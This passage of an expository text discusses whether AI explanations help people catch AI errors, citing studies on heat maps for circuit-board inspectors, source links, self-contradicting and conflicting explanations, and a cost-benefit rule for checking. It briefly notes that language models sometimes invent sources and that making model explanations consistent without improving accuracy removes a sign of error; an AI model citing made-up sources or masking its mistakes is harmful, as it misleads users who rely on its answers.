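Some of the best evidence that explanations can inform people also comes from the circuit-board example, an experiment by Senoner and colleagues on manufacturing inspectors. According to the text that Truss and colleagues' language model wrote, heat maps raised the share of defective boards that inspectors caught from 82.0% to 93.0%, with no loss of speed. Balanced accuracy, which also takes account of the good boards passed, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%.

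These figures imply that, for every 100 defective boards and 1,000 good ones, heat maps reduced the number of missed defects from 18 to 7 and the number of good boards wrongly rejected from 48 to 4. Because both kinds of error fell, the heat maps must have done more than make inspectors more willing to reject boards, which would have caught more defects but also increased wrongful rejections.

The heat map probably helped because it showed inspectors where to look, and they could then see for themselves whether a component was missing or crooked. It did not have to persuade them that the model was right. An attribution for a refused loan does not allow this kind of check. It may point to the applicant's card use, but the bank's representative cannot tell from card use whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Pafla and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argued similarly in 2023 that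 explanations based on the importance of input variables typically do not let people verify an AI's recommendation.

Even when a check is possible, people have to think it worth the effort. It pays if

cost of checking < chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error

Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong, a check finds 80% of the errors, and each error takes an hour to fix. A check is then worth making only if it takes less than 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. Following a link to the relevant paragraph might take 30 seconds, but reading a 40-page document would take far too long. An explanation that shortens a check can therefore lead people to make checks they would otherwise skip.

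In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more. The benefit depends on people opening the links and on the sources being relevant, and a link that nobody opens could still make an answer look more credible. Kim and colleagues cite another study in which participants rarely clicked on links, and note that language models sometimes invent sources.

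People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers in the experiment contained a contradiction. If developers train models to write more consistently without making their answers more accurate, readers will lose one of the few signs of an error that they can spot without knowing the subject.

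A conflict between two explanations can also expose an error. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when a visual explanation conflicted with a written one. When both explanations were wrong in the same way, they could doubly mislead people. A second explanation is therefore a useful check only if it can conflict with the first, which is unlikely if a language model writes it to fit the visual explanation.

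An explanation that matches people's own reasoning does not always mislead them. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which highlighting the parts of an AI's explanation that fitted the user's own reasons made people agree with the AI more often but accept fewer of its mistakes. This may be because little of the explanation fitted when the AI was wrong, so people could quickly notice the mistake from the lack of highlights. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, by contrast, each answer came with highlights chosen to support it, so people could not judge whether an answer was right from the presence of highlights.
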